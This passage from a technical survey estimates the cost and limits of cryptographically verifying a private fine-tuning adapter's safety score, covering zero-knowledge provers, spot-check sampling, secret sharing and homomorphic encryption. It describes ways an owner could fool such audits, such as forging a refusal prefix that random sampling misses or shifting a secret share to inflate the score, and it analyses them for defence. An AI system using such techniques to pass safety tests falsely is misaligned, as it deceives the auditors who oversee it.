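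The design as described hashes each example without first adding a secret random string, so an auditor who sees an example's hash could hash a suspected record and check whether the two hashes match.

The owner also has to prove how it chose the examples for each step. Otherwise it could commit to a large, balanced dataset and train only on the few hundred examples that weaken refusals. VFT offers two modes:

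- In public sampling, a shared seed determines the choice and the auditor recomputes it. The owner must not pick the seed, or it could try many.
- In private sampling, the owner hides which examples it used and proves only that they belong to the dataset. This took 17.9 seconds per step in the tests, compared with 16.8 for public sampling. But the owner supplies the hidden seed, so it can repeat the training with different seeds and keep the run it likes best.

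The owner can also prove that it stayed within quotas, such as at most 600 medical examples per pass through the data. No run in the tests exceeded its quotas, and proofs failed as intended when the experimenters changed the learning rate or one of AdamW's constants. However, the owner assigns the category labels, so the proof doesn't detect a mislabelled example.

The owner combines the proofs to avoid handing over thousands of them. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the owner can prove that it checked two proofs and found both valid. Doing this in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, reduces 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds. Combining them took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and the final proof is 4.1 MB and takes 181 milliseconds to check. Without combining, the auditor would receive about 2.2 GB of proofs and need 76 seconds to check them. Each step's proof includes hashes of the model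 before and after that step, so the owner can't skip or reorder steps.

Proving takes 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with sequences of 2,048 tokens. The fixed-point arithmetic raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.2% and 2.9%.

These results warrant caution. The paper names neither the base model nor the proof software. It reports 10,000 steps per pass through the data, but 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make only 3,125 steps. If each step covers 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, VFT would be nearly 1,000 times faster per token than VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, with at most four times as many GPUs.

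Doubling the rank from 8 to 16 increases VFT's proving time by 86%, which is surprising because most of the work should come from the frozen network, which doesn't depend on the rank. This may be because the proofs don't fully cover the frozen layers, in which case an owner might be able to feed false activations to the adapter. VeriLoRA's figures are a safer basis for estimates until someone reproduces VFT's on a named model.

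### The cost of a whole run

| System and model | One step | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, VGG-11 | About 15 min | 250 hours |
| VeriLoRA, 3 billion parameters | 122 s | 34 hours |
| VeriLoRA, OPT-13B | 249 s | 69 hours |
| VeriLoRA, 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens, measured by Xia and colleagues | 327 s | 91 hours |
| VFT, unnamed model, rank 8 | 16.8 s | 4.7 hours |
| VFT, unnamed model, rank 16 | 31.2 s | 8.7 hours |

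Each VeriLoRA step uses one example. With 64 examples per step, proving 1,000 steps could take up to 64 times as long, or 90 to 185 days on one GPU for the models in the original tests. The owner can shorten this by training the adapter first, saving every intermediate version, and then proving different steps on multiple GPUs at the same time.

Small runs are already practical. Proving one pass over 100 examples, one per step, would take 3.4 to 6.9 hours.

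Checking only some of the training steps takes less computation. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the trainer seals a record of every step, and the auditor then recomputes a random selection. Training data that is harmful but properly committed is outside the method's scope. The auditor also sees the weights and data, so the method doesn't suit a private adapter as it stands, but an owner could seal its records in the same way and give zero-knowledge proofs of the selected steps. With VeriLoRA, proving 10 steps of a 200-step run would take 20 to 42 minutes.

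Random checks work well against a trainer who cuts corners throughout, but less well against an owner who is deliberately hiding something. By the formula in ReplayAudit, checking 10 of 200 steps at random gives a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten invalid steps, but only a 5% chance of finding a single invalid step. The owner needs only one, because the owner can replace the whole adapter in that step and train honestly before and after it. To catch that step with 95% probability, the auditor would have to check 190 of the 200 steps.

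## Measured cost of proving inference at language-model scale

An owner who proves a safety score has to prove at least one forward pass per test question, so the cost depends mostly on the prover's speed. Provers have become much faster since 2024 and can now handle models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters on one GPU. Proving a test of 500 long conversations costs tens of dollars. However, the fastest systems differ in what they hide and how much of a reply they check, and none of the benchmarks below used a private adapter.

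### From one token of GPT-2 to whole conversations

zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for models with billions of parameters. By Solberg's account, it took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove 2,048 tokens through the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, after spending 986 seconds on a one-time commitment to the weights. zkGPT followed in 2025 with a much smaller model, proving the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, argue that neither system covers a complete inference, because zkGPT handles only a single token and zkLLM only certain components, such as softmax. If they are right, comparisons with zkLLM's time understate the later progress.

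Several systems from 2026 use the same method as Sable and prove a whole text with one forward pass. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved GPT-2 inference on a 512-token text in about 205 seconds, or 0.40 seconds per token. They report a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT, most of which probably comes from making one proof instead of 512. Checking time fell from 73 minutes to 0.42 seconds.

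zkAgent also covers the tools that a model calls while working. It ties each tool's result to a proof that the tool really returned it, and it proved a real coding-assistant session in about 100 seconds. An auditor testing an adapter for agents would need something like this, because otherwise the owner could invent tool results that lead the model to a safe answer.

DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and its proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Splitting the work among several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. The start-up Attestable announced another prover in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, this prover accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens and requires integer matrix multiplication, and Attestable labels its benchmarks on one H100 GPU as alpha results.

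VerInf, an open-source system, proved inference on a far larger model, Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and 17.7 hours to check the 93.6 GB proof. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves 1,024 tokens of inference on the same model in about a minute. Sable, which appeared the same month, does something similar for models with about 32 billion parameters.

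| System and model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | — | — | Yes |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core CPU | — | 21.8 s | — | — | Yes |
| zkAgent, GPT-2 | — | 512 | 205 s | — | 0.42 s | — |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | — | 174 | 60 s | — | 1–3.7 s | — |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | — | 86 | 60 s | — | 1–3.7 s | — |
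| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | DGX Spark | 1,000 | 14.3 h | 93.6 GB | 17.7 h | — |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 1,024 | 58 s | 19 MB | 17–21 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, same, 24 requests | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 19 MB each | 17–21 s each | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable, same, 4 texts | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 239 MiB | 27 s | No |
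| Sable, same, 1 long text | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | No |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106 MiB | 20 s | No |

A dash marks a missing figure. The table leaves out zkLLMPoT, whose times of 41 to 59 seconds are sums of separately measured operations.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The most obvious differences are in hardware and model size. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the A100 in the zkLLM row. To adjust for model size, he divides each proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve takes 0.56 with 24 requests at once and about 3.5 with a single request.

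The FlashProve figures count only the parameters that each token uses. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of each layer come in many alternative versions, called experts, and a router chooses among them for each token, so each token uses about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. Dividing by all 400 billion would make FlashProve look about 25 times faster.

The length of the text also matters, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable takes 1.57 times as long for one text of 16,384 tokens as for four of 4,096, although the total is the same. FlashProve's figures are for 1,024 tokens, where attention is a small part of the work.

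The proofs also differ in what they guarantee. Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, while FlashProve's cover only one token by default. However, only FlashProve hides the weights, so neither system guarantees everything the other does.

Most of these times leave out setup. Sable takes about 24 minutes to compile its software for each machine and type of GPU, and the first proof after the program starts is about 10% slower than the rest. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model.

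### How FlashProve works

During setup, the provider encodes the weights and commits to them, and the user downloads about 6 MB. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The provider answers each request normally and makes the proof afterwards, possibly on other hardware. A user could therefore act on a bad answer before the proof arrives, but an auditor running a test can wait for it. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the router's choices, but not the architecture.

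Part of the speed comes from proving only the experts that a token uses. In each mixture-of-experts layer of Llama 4 Maverick, the router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. The proof must also show that the router chose correctly, because otherwise a provider could pick whichever experts gave the answer it wanted.

Batching reduces the time per request further, from about 58 seconds for a single request to 9.3 seconds each for a batch of 24, which takes 223 seconds in total. This is because the GPU works on several requests at once, and they share the data showing that the weights match the commitment. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 and 123 for batches of 64, but batches of 64 don't run reliably on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

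The weights are about 232 GB, so FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU a few layers at a time. The proofs use hash functions and a 64-bit field, which avoids zkLLM's slow elliptic-curve arithmetic.

FlashProve's developers compared its GPU time with that of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took 72 times as long for 24 requests and 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The comparison covers only prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. A GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates a reply one token at a time, so the ratio would be smaller for requests with long replies.

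FlashProve comes with two proof checkers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The developers proved in Lean that the slow checker accepts only statements covered by their soundness theorem, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof. A cautious auditor can therefore use the slow one. An adapter's owner has no such safeguard, because the program that makes the proofs is unverified and a mistake in it could reveal the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes Anthropic describing the work as "intermediate progress".

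### How Sable works

Solberg ran Sable on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. One proof of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds, which costs 6.4 cents at a public price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Putting four texts in one proof reduces the cost to 4.4 cents per text, because the texts share the work on the weights.

Proving time hardly depends on the input text. Random tokens took 92.5 seconds and a passage from Wikipedia took 92.3, so an auditor can estimate how long a test will take before choosing the questions. The model's design matters more. Qwen3-32B has the same depth and width as Qwen2.5-32B but 64 attention heads instead of 40, and it takes 121.8 seconds.

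A proof involves far more intermediate values than GPU or main memory can hold. Sable therefore goes through the model twice, first to commit to each layer's values and then to prove them, from the last layer to the first. It holds at most one layer's values at a time and recomputes them when it needs them again.

Much of the remaining speed comes from keeping the GPU busy. A proof of 4,096 tokens has about 3,800 small sumcheck rounds per layer, and each has to wait for a hash of the previous messages. Sable computes these hashes on the GPU, which would otherwise sit idle much of the time waiting for the main processor. It also records the sequence of GPU operations for one middle layer and replays it for the others, which cut the proving time from 133 seconds to 106 during development.

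Mixtures of experts benefit less from Sable than from FlashProve. Each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters, but the proof takes 84.7 seconds, only slightly less than for Qwen2.5-32B. The work for attention and for the weight commitment doesn't shrink when each token uses fewer experts. Per parameter used, FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less time.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running Qwen2.5-32B in Solberg's own integer program. It takes about 90 times as long as running the model in SGLang, a faster program that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. That factor is close to FlashProve's.

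These factors assume replies of only 16 tokens, and longer replies would lower them. Proving time depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it the model wrote, but the model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. At the 37.4 milliseconds per token that Solberg measured, a 500-token reply takes about 20 seconds to generate. Proving a 4,096-token conversation that includes such a reply would take less than five times as long as running the model. If the server generated many replies at once, it would spend less time on each, and the factor would be higher.

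### The price of a 500-conversation test

At Sable's rate, a test of 500 conversations with 4,096 tokens each takes

500 × 92.5 s = 46,250 s, or about 12.8 GPU-hours

and costs about $32. Without proofs, the same conversations would take about 15 minutes and cost 65 cents. If the adapted model passes all 500, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.6% of the pool from which the questions came.

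| Test | GPU time | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 500 conversations of 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 12.8 h | $32 |
| The same, four conversations per proof | 8.8 h | $22 |
| The same, one per proof, Qwen3-32B | 16.9 h | $42 |
| 500 conversations of 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 55 h | $138 |
| 2,995 conversations of 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | 77 h | $192 |

The last row is the number of questions needed to show a failure rate below 0.1%. Since the conversations are independent, the owner can rent ten GPUs and finish the 500-conversation test in under 80 minutes.

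The savings from putting four conversations in one proof may be hard to get in practice, because Sable requires all four prompts to be the same length, and likewise all four replies. Models rarely write replies of equal length, so the owner would have to group conversations by prompt and reply length.

The 500 proofs total about 66 GiB, and the auditor needs 2.6 hours on one processor core to check them.

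The adapter would add a little to these figures. At rank 16 and width 4,096, it needs less than 1% as many multiplications as the base matrices it modifies, but the prover also has to round the results and check their ranges.

### Keeping the adapter hidden

The $32 test would not keep an adapter secret, because about 150 Sable proofs, less than a third of the test, could be enough to reveal it. The proofs also leak some intermediate values. Solberg plans to add zero-knowledge layers but hasn't built them. If these layers added only 3% to proving time, as Dalal reports for VEIL, the test would cost about $33.

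Because FlashProve already hides the weights, an owner could merge the adapter into the base model and treat the result as one secret model. FlashProve handles 24 requests at a time, so 500 conversations need 21 batches, or about 1.3 GPU-hours. Committing to the merged model takes another 39 minutes, and the owner has to repeat that for every new version of the adapter. At the same $2.50 per GPU-hour, the total is about $5.

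But each of these conversations can have at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. The owner can't get around this limit by cutting a 4,096-token conversation into four pieces, because later tokens depend on earlier ones through attention. Tests of longer conversations therefore need a different system or a future version of FlashProve.

Merging may also damage the adapter. The benchmark used 4-bit weights, which can take only 16 values before scaling. If the owner adds a small change to such a weight and rounds the result to 4 bits again, the change may disappear. Keeping B and A as separate, higher-precision matrices would avoid this, but FlashProve would have to support them.

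### Checking every token of a reply

An auditor who wants to read the replies needs proof that the adapted model generated all of each reply. Sable's price already includes proving the full reply. With FlashProve's default setting, 500 replies of 300 tokens each would need 150,000 proofs, one per token. At 24 proofs every 223 seconds, these would take about 387 GPU-hours and cost nearly $1,000.

FlashProve has an option that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. The developers found no measurable increase in proving time, so the price stays at about $5. In their test, the prover covered 39.1 reply tokens per second, or about 110 tokens per second counting the prompt. The option applies a looser standard than greedy choice, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling at all. An auditor who wants to know how often a model gives a harmful answer at its normal temperature, the setting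 that controls randomness, needs a system that checks sampling. Sable does this with almost no extra proving time, and its proof at temperature 1 took 92.3 seconds.

### Adapters on phones

A phone that trains an adapter on its owner's messages may never send that adapter anywhere. To prove the adapter's safety score, the phone would have to run the prover itself, and current provers need far more hardware than a phone has.

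| Prover and model | GPU memory | Main memory |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 80 GB card | About 290 GB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 37 GiB | 101 GiB |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 72 GiB | 175 GiB |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens | 18 GiB | 72 GiB |

A typical phone has 8 to 16 GB of memory in total. These benchmarks exaggerate how much memory a phone would need, because it would run a much smaller model. Most of FlashProve's memory holds the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, and a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters would need much less. Speed would still be a problem, because the zkLLMPoT estimates for models of about that size come to about 50 seconds per question on an A100. A phone's processor is much slower, and a test needs hundreds of questions.

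Making the adapter smaller barely reduces the work of proving inference, because the phone would have to prove nearly the same forward pass even if the private part of a personal model were only eight numbers.

The user could rent a server to make the proofs, but the prover needs the adapter's weights, so the server's operator could read them. Users who have a home computer with a large GPU could avoid this by making the proofs there. A phone could more plausibly prove a norm bound, which takes one processor thread roughly half an hour.

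### Proving only a random sample

Song's FlashProve-Next saves work by proving only some parts of a computation. It leaves the provider's normal floating-point program unchanged. The program records the values passing between operations, and the provider commits to them after the reply is complete. A hash of the commitment then selects random operations and reply tokens for the provider to prove. Each check recomputes one operation from its committed inputs and allows a margin for rounding.

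If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, a cheater's chance of success is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a cheater might privately try 2⁶⁴ commitments, which still keeps the chance below 2⁻⁴⁰. Operations that take more computation are more likely to be sampled, so σ measures the share of total computation, not the share of operations.

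FlashProve-Next takes samples from three separate pools, and the number of samples depends on how small an error the auditor wants to rule out:

| Smallest wrong fraction ruled out | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

A live auditor can reduce the number of samples needed by supplying the random seed after the commitment, because the provider then can't search in private for a lucky sample. Song's version uses 153 samples and gives a cheater at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

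The default setting offers no guarantee against a provider that skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the reply's tokens. Song accepts this because FlashProve-Next is meant to catch providers that cheat to save money, for example by switching to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation wrong.

An owner trying to pass a safety test needs to change very little. Suppose the model would answer a harmful request, and the owner replaces the first 10 tokens of a 200-token reply with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The model may then continue the refusal with 190 genuine tokens. Only 5% of the tokens are false, and 105 random samples miss all of them about once in 220 attempts. With a hash-based sample, the owner can make those attempts in private. Even with a live auditor and 51 samples, the forgery goes undetected about 7% of the time.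 The owner needs to forge only the replies that would otherwise fail, but an adapter that fails often would require many forgeries, so spot checks could still deter its owner.

Weighting samples by amount of computation creates another problem for adapters. An owner who left the adapter out of the tested computation would change under 1% of the multiplications at each adapted matrix, and 105 samples weighted by computation alone would miss that part about 44% of the time. FlashProve-Next reduces this risk by also attributing an error to operations up to three steps downstream. It would be safer to prove all of the adapter's products and sample only the base model's, although errors in the sampled part could still change the answers.

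Sampling hasn't yet made the proofs fast. With 153 samples, FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds on an 84 GB GPU to prove a reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Sable takes about a fifth of that time to prove an entire 4,096-token conversation with a model 50 times larger. FlashProve-Next does more to protect secrets and works with ordinary floating-point programs. Its work also depends mostly on the sampled parts, so it may compare better on large models. A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B took 1.49 seconds, but that proof used public weights and covered a much narrower statement.

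If the prover in a spot check reveals the sampled operations openly, the auditor sees their inputs, outputs and weights, which may include parts of B or A. Song notes that the prototype of SLP, an earlier sampling system, drops zero knowledge for speed. FlashProve-Next keeps the sampled values inside a zero-knowledge proof and is also meant to hide the model's depth and width, although current versions reveal its approximate dimensions. Song has not yet proved that the faster version, which produced the 450-second result, is zero-knowledge.

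For models with public weights, the user can check the computation without any proof from the server. *Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of that name, has the user send matrix–vector products to a server and check the answers. The general method is to choose a secret random vector e and compute eᵀW in advance. When the server returns y as the value of Wx, the user tests whether

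eᵀy = (eᵀW)x

For example, let W have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and let e be (3, 1). Then eᵀW is (22, 26). If x is (1, 2), the correct answer Wx is (17, 23), and e · (17, 23) and (22, 26) · x both equal 74. If the server returns (17, 24), the first product is 75 and the user rejects the answer. At width 4,096, the test needs about 8,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. For Llama 4, the user stores 3.3 GB instead of about 400 GB of weights, and the server does no work beyond running the model.

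An auditor could use this method for the base model's part of an adapted model, but would have to see the inputs and outputs of every matrix. Together with the public weights, these reveal the adapter, just as the answers in ZKLoRA do.

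## Secure multiparty and encrypted evaluation of a private adapter

To make a zero-knowledge proof of a test score, the adapter's owner has to see the questions. Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption let the owner and the auditor run the test together without showing the owner the questions or the auditor the adapter, so the auditor can reuse its questions. But these methods take much longer per token than the fastest proofs, and most rely on everyone following the protocol.

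If the two sides exchange activations unencrypted, as in ZKLoRA, the auditor can work out the adapter from the owner's replies, and the owner can work out the auditor's prompts from the activations. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) recovered prompts from hidden states with almost perfect accuracy for several models with public weights.

### Multiplying two secret numbers

Secret sharing splits each number in the computation into two random-looking shares that add up to the number. The owner keeps one share and the auditor keeps the other. The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages.

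Multiplication is harder because the product of x = x₀ + x₁ and y = y₀ + y₁ contains x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, and neither party knows both factors of these terms. The standard solution, as *SecureRouter* (2026) notes, is a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c. The parties receive shares of all three numbers before the test, but neither party learns the numbers themselves.

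Suppose that x = 7, y = 5 and the triple is (3, 2, 6). The parties compute shares of x − a and y − b, and then show each other those shares. Both now know that the differences are 4 and 3. Since x = a + 4 and y = b + 3,

xy = c + 4b + 3a + 4 × 3 = 6 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 35

Each party computes its share of this sum from its shares of a, b and c, and only the owner adds the final 12. The table uses small shares for readability, but real shares are random numbers modulo 2⁶⁴ or modulo a prime.

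| Value | Owner's share | Auditor's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| y | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| c | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| x − a, opened | 9 | −5 | 4 |
| y − b, opened | −4 | 7 | 3 |
| xy | 45 | −10 | 35 |

The opened values 4 and 3 reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. The parties need a new triple for each multiplication, because if they reused a = 3 to hide another secret, the difference between the two opened numbers would equal the difference between the secrets. A helper called a dealer can prepare the triples but must not collude with either party. Without a dealer, the owner and auditor can generate them together, which takes much longer.

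### What a public base model saves

At an adapted matrix, the parties have to compute Wx + B(Ax), where x is split into secret shares x₀ and x₁. The owner computes Wx₀ and the auditor computes Wx₁. These add up to Wx, so the largest multiplication needs no messages. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to speed up private inference with LoRA adapters. The method works only if the owner keeps B and A separate from W. This reduces the multiplications between secret numbers by a factor of 25 at width 3,200 and rank 64, and by a factor of 128 at width 4,096 and rank 16.

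The products with B and A do need communication. Triples also work for whole matrices, with random matrices in place of a and b. For each token, the parties open masked copies of x, which has 4,096 entries, and Ax, which has 16. They need to open the masked B and A only once. At 8 bytes per number, each party sends about 33 KB per token for each adapted matrix, or 4.2 MB per token for 128 matrices.

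The rest of the network takes far more communication. After the first adapted matrix, every activation depends on the secret adapter, so the parties have to compute even the base model's softmaxes and activation functions on secret shares. These functions involve comparisons, exponentials and divisions, and the parties have to exchange many messages for each of these operations and for rounding after a multiplication.

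Rathee and colleagues found that, with a third computing party or a dealer, these operations account for over 88% of both the running time and the communication at 2,048 tokens. Keeping the adapter separate therefore helps little when the model reads a prompt, although it makes generating tokens 1.8 to 1.9 times faster. With only two parties, multiplications take 92% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter model, and separating the adapter makes reading the prompt 4.9 times faster, but the other operations still account for 72.5% of the data sent.

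Adapting only the last layers saves time and communication more reliably, because the auditor can run the earlier layers on its questions by itself. Rathee and colleagues fine-tuned only half of a model's 26 layers, and both time and communication fell by about half in every setting. The resulting models kept 93% to 100% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

### Seconds and gigabytes per token

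PUMA, from 2023, was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that it takes about 5 minutes per generated token with three parties. BumbleBee then ran a model of the same size with only two parties. SIGMA, from 2024, is much faster, but it needs a dealer to prepare large one-time keys, which serve a similar purpose to triples. The figures below come from *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), which reviews 62 systems.

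| System | Model size | Parties | Hardware or network | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 7 billion | Three | 20 Gb/s local network | 164 s per token, not counting the prompt | 2.1 GB per token |
| BumbleBee | 7 billion | Two | CPUs | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token |
| SIGMA | 7–13 billion | Two and a dealer | GPUs, 9.4 Gb/s local network | 23–38 s per pass | 12–19 GB per pass, plus 255–419 GB of keys |

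The rows do not allow a fair comparison. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results are directly comparable. SIGMA's time, for example, excludes the time needed to generate and deliver the keys.

Progress on these systems since 2024 has been modest. *FuseFSS* (2026) cuts SIGMA's time by about 26% on BERT-large, a much smaller model, and needs about a quarter less key material. Among models that use all their weights for every token, the largest that any of the 62 systems ran under full cryptographic protection is still SIGMA's, with 13 billion parameters. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 2.8 billion of them. Das and colleagues estimate that SIGMA would take about 115 seconds per pass on a 70-billion-parameter model, with 1.4 TB of keys.

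Suppose an auditor wants to measure a 7-billion-parameter adapted model's loss on 300 fixed replies, using one pass for each question and reply, which together are about 128 tokens long. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 22 seconds per pass for SIGMA on a model of this size, so the 300 passes would take 1.8 hours. But SIGMA's keys would total about 77 TB, which would take 18 hours to send at 9.4 Gb/s.

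Letting the model write its own replies takes much longer. A zero-knowledge proof can cover a finished reply with one pass, but in secure computation the parties must compute each token before they can start on the next, so each token needs its own pass. Pal and colleagues measured 2,260 seconds for 100 tokens. At that rate, 300 such replies would take nearly eight days.

A slow connection makes each pass take longer, but SIGMA reports almost the same time over a 305 Mb/s link, 22.2 seconds, as over a faster one. Sending its 12 GB of messages over the slower link would take more than five minutes, so the reported time probably leaves out most of them.

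### Testing under encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the questions and keeps the key. The owner runs the model on the encrypted questions and returns an encrypted result, which only the auditor can read. The owner knows all the weights, so it can first merge the adapter into the base model. The auditor and owner need no third party and exchange messages only at the start and the end.

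Recent systems use the CKKS scheme, which encrypts thousands of decimal numbers at once and computes on them approximately. When the ciphertexts can't support any more multiplications, the owner has to refresh them with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping.

| System | Model | Work measured | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens, one pass | One H100 | 366 s |
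| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens, one pass | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens, one pass | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens, one pass | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens, one pass | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | One generated token | One H100 | 544 s |

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Themis in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026) present TurboFHE in *TurboFHE*. Das and colleagues put the time for NEXUS, a 2025 system, at about 28 minutes for a single token on four A100 GPUs.

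TurboFHE would take 7.1 hours on one RTX PRO 6000 to process 300 questions of 128 tokens each, which would cost about $18 at the price used for Sable above, $2.50 per GPU-hour. This is affordable, but the texts are short. Per parameter and token, TurboFHE takes about 120 times as long as Sable takes to make a proof on the same type of GPU.

Public weights help less here than with secret sharing, because multiplying an encrypted vector by a known matrix still takes a lot of computation. In *MOAI*'s (2026) breakdown for one token of Llama-3-8B, these products take about three quarters of each layer's time.

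Generating text is again the hard part. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents AR-HE, which runs the whole loop under encryption, including choosing each token and feeding it back into the model. For GPT-2 small, processing the prompt takes 4,630 seconds, and a 100-token reply would take more than 16 hours. Letting the auditor decrypt the scores and choose each token would save only about 2% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, Kanpak and Unat project 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token. That may fall considerably, since their bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an H100 and the one by You and colleagues takes 19 milliseconds, although with different settings.

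CKKS can only add and multiply, so these systems replace softmax and the other non-linear functions with polynomials, each accurate only within a certain range. Fan and colleagues chose the ranges by running the model on ordinary text and adding a safety margin, but they note that this does not guarantee that every input stays within them. Safety questions are often unusual text, and an adapter can shift the activations further, so an auditor would want evidence that the ranges hold for the adapter being audited when it is given safety questions.

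Fan and colleagues also don't try to protect the weights from the person asking the questions. You and colleagues decrypt the model's final hidden states to check their accuracy, but an auditor who saw those states could copy the adapter, as Xie and colleagues showed. The owner would therefore have to compute the score under encryption too, and return only the score.

The parties could also swap roles. The owner encrypts the adapter, and the auditor runs the model on its own questions. The auditor knows the computation was right because it ran it. But it needs the owner to decrypt the score, and a dishonest auditor could send an encrypted piece of the adapter for the owner to decrypt instead.

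### When the owner cheats

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that all parties follow the protocol but may try to learn more than they should. Four allow for parties who cheat. The first assumption suits a hospital that wants to query a model without revealing patient records, but it is a poor fit for a safety test, where the owner wants to pass and might gain a lot by cheating.

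The adapter's owner can easily falsify a test score if the protocol has no protection against cheating. Suppose the model answers 450 of 500 questions safely in a secret-shared test, so that each party ends up with an additive share of 450. The owner can add 45 to its share, and the auditor will read a score of 495. Under homomorphic encryption, the owner can skip running the model and return a ciphertext that decrypts to 500.

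Protocols that resist cheating attach a check value to every shared number. The parties hold shares of a random key α that neither of them knows, and for every shared x they also hold shares of αx. To avoid detection, an owner who adds 45 to x must also add 45α to the check value, which requires guessing α. In a large prime field, the chance of a correct guess is negligible. The parties must carry these extra shares through the whole computation and prepare triples with check values, which slows the test further.

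Even this guarantees a correct result only for the adapter that the owner enters, which may not be the deployed one. The owner therefore has to commit to the deployed adapter beforehand, and the parties have to check that the shared adapter matches that commitment.

Computing a hash of the adapter on shares would be slow. A cheaper check uses the commitments described earlier, which let the owner prove a weighted sum of hidden entries:

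1. The owner commits to the adapter and to one extra random number, the mask.
2. The owner enters both into the computation as shares with check values.
3. The auditor picks a random weight for every adapter entry. The parties compute the weighted sum of the shared entries, add the mask and open the result.
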